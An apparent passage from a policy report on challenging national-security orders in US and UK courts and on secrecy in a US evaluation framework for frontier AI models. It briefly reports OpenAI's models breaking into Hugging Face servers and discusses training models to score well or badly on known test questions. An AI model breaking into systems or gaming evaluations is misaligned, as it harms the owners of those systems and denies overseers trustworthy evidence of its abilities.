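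Suppose the President ordered Fernhill's investor to sell its shares. If officials had relied on company registers and news reports, the investor could see that evidence and point out that they had confused its backer with another company of the same name. If they had relied on an intercepted phone call, *Ralls* would allow them to withhold it as classified, and the investor might not learn of the mistake.

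### Challenging a refused Conditional Approval

A company that is denied a Conditional Approval is in a weaker position than Ralls, because Ralls already owned its wind farms and the company is asking for a permission it has never had. The constitutional right to a fair procedure protects existing property, and a company generally has no property right in a permit that officials are free to refuse.

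The Department of War's guidance describes the department's decisions as final. This probably rules out an appeal within the department, but guidance can't prevent a company from suing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can usually ask a federal judge to set aside an agency's final decision as arbitrary or unlawful. The Act also generally requires an agency that denies a written application to briefly explain why. Fernhill should ask for that explanation, although the department might offer only "unacceptable supply risk".

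Companies occasionally win such cases. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. Officials had relied largely on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and on an award its founder had received for services to Chinese socialism. The judge could see how weak this evidence was because the department had to explain its decision.

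Courts seem more willing to correct a definition than a judgement about danger. In 2024 an appeals court let the FCC keep video cameras made by the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua on the Covered List, but found its definition of "critical infrastructure" too broad. Fernhill would therefore probably do better arguing that its robot wasn't foreign-produced than that it was safe.

AI developers have even fewer legal options. Designation as a covered frontier model imposes no duty, so a court might see nothing to overturn. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June does much more damage, but Congress has exempted export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Protect Democracy alleges that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. A constitutional claim based on *Ralls* might still be possible, but the developer's customers would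 have lost access long before a judge heard it.

### Challenging a British order

A company that wants to challenge a final order under the National Security and Investment Act normally has 28 days to go to court, instead of the usual three months. Ministers must publish a summary of their reasons, which gives the company some idea of what to argue, but they can leave out anything that would harm national security. The judge considers whether ministers acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, but doesn't decide the security question afresh.

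If the case involves secret evidence, the court can hear it in a closed session, where a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the company's interests. Companies like Ralls have no equivalent under American law, so the British procedure gives a company a better chance of exposing weak evidence. But once the advocate has seen the secret material, they generally can't discuss it with the company. The company may therefore never learn of an error it could have corrected, such as an intelligence report of a meeting that never took place.

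A court challenge to a government order on national security grounds is unlikely to succeed. LetterOne, an investment company with Russian shareholders, challenged an order to sell Upp, a small broadband provider in eastern England. In 2024 the High Court upheld the order and gave ministers wide latitude on national security.

### The argument for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the AI evaluation legitimately need to remain secret and that its tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. The fuller case goes roughly like this:

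1. A published threshold tells adversaries which abilities American officials fear, and perhaps which attacks they can't yet stop.
2. A developer that knows the threshold can build a model that scores just below it and avoid review.
3. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, so the score no longer means much.
4. Agencies should therefore keep all of this secret.

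As with the patent screening list, the danger depends on how much detail officials publish. Saying that a model can "take over a well-defended company network without help" reveals very little, since Britain published almost exactly that about GPT-6.2 Astra in December. Listing the military systems a model had entered would be more dangerous.

Companies do design products to stay just below a published limit. After the United States restricted exports of fast AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold a version there with a slower connection between chips. It was nearly as useful for training AI, and officials had to tighten the rule a year later. But if a limit is well chosen, staying below it serves the rule's purpose. For example, a developer that removes enough hacking ability from its model to avoid review makes the public safer. Designing to a limit is a problem when the test measures something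 too narrow, and keeping the test secret makes that flaw harder to find.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for test questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI kept the 600 questions in its chemistry benchmark away from models because, according to its head of policy, models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Keeping the questions secret didn't stop Scale from describing its method and publishing overall results for about 30 models. The best model answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly.

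### The argument against secrecy

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an evaluation is useful because it gives the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, which a secret evaluation can't do. This slightly overstates the case, because a secret evaluation could still lead a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before release. But the public would have to trust that the evaluation was sound.

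CISA, which shares responsibility for the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA may make up for these losses, but nobody outside the agencies can tell whether it does.

Secrecy also hides simple misunderstandings. For example, the framework reportedly limits which employees can access a model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's staff, who might then be unable to use their model freely during the review. It could just as well mean government employees, which would be an ordinary precaution against leaks. Developers planning a release need to know which reading is right, and publishing one sentence would be enough to clarify it.

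Secrecy could also hide favouritism. When the government let some organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again in June, it called them "trusted partners" but did not disclose their names or how it had chosen them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials have generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Nolan adds that these companies fear customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest developers. This does not prove that officials have favoured anyone, but if they had, the excluded companies would have no records to prove it.

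AI companies have recently been more open than the government about embarrassing failures. After OpenAI's models broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy points out that researchers working on this kind of failure can't find out whether the government tests for it in its review.

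### A developer that can't tell whether its model is covered

A hypothetical company of 60 people has a closed model that finds and repairs software flaws, so the model may well be good at hacking too. Nobody invited the company to the White House in August.

The framework is supposed to let developers ask whether a model is covered. But this company hasn't seen the framework, so it doesn't know whom to ask, how long an answer takes or whether a "yes" comes with an explanation. It may lose a customer if it holds the model back for an unnecessary review, but if it releases the model without asking, the NSA might later designate the model as covered.

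Secrecy prevents this company from aiming just below the threshold. But it also prevents the company from taking steps officials would presumably welcome, such as leaving certain hacking exercises out of the training data to stay well below the threshold.

A large developer can work out roughly where the threshold is. Suppose its last three models scored 40, 55 and 70 on a public hacking benchmark, and officials told it that only the third was covered. The threshold probably corresponds to a score between 55 and 70. The classified benchmark won't match the public one exactly, but each new release narrows the range. The companies with the most powerful models can therefore estimate the threshold soonest, and they are the companies officials would most want to keep from gaming the test.

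Most of the small company's difficulties come from the unpublished procedure, which would be of little use to a foreign intelligence service. Publishing the framework with any classified lines removed would solve them. If officials designated the company's model, it would still need to know some of their reasons. Otherwise it couldn't discover mistakes such as testers counting successful repairs as attacks.

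### Middle courses

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and one other group, accept that officials may need to withhold some portions, but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. This division is reasonable if "standards" means the kinds of ability that officials look for rather than the exact passing score.

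Published summaries of results would help too. In a June letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The agency would write these summaries itself, though, and could leave out its own mistakes. They would be more convincing if they also reported how hard the testers had tried.

Officials could also show the threshold to developers' employees who have security clearances. This would suit a company that already does classified work, but the 60-person company probably has nobody with a clearance, and getting one can take months. A cleared engineer couldn't tell uncleared colleagues why they should change the model. Showing cleared staff the threshold would reduce mistaken submissions, but it would widen the gap between large and small developers.

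An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can read classified files and could check whether officials had applied the same threshold to every company. The NSA, Commerce and the Treasury each have one. The National Cyber Director's office and the science office also hold some of the disputed records, but they belong to the White House, which has no inspector general. Inspectors general also have less job security since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

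Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, so officials could show the relevant committees the threshold and the test results. But Khanna had to write to the Commerce Secretary to ask why officials had stopped CAISI's reports, which suggests that members can't count on getting such briefings. Members also can't repeat classified information to voters or to a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly.

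A regular public report would be more useful to that company. CFIUS already sends Congress an annual report and publishes a version without the classified parts. A similar report on AI models could give the number developers submitted, the number officials designated, the average wait for an answer, and how many submissions came from small companies.
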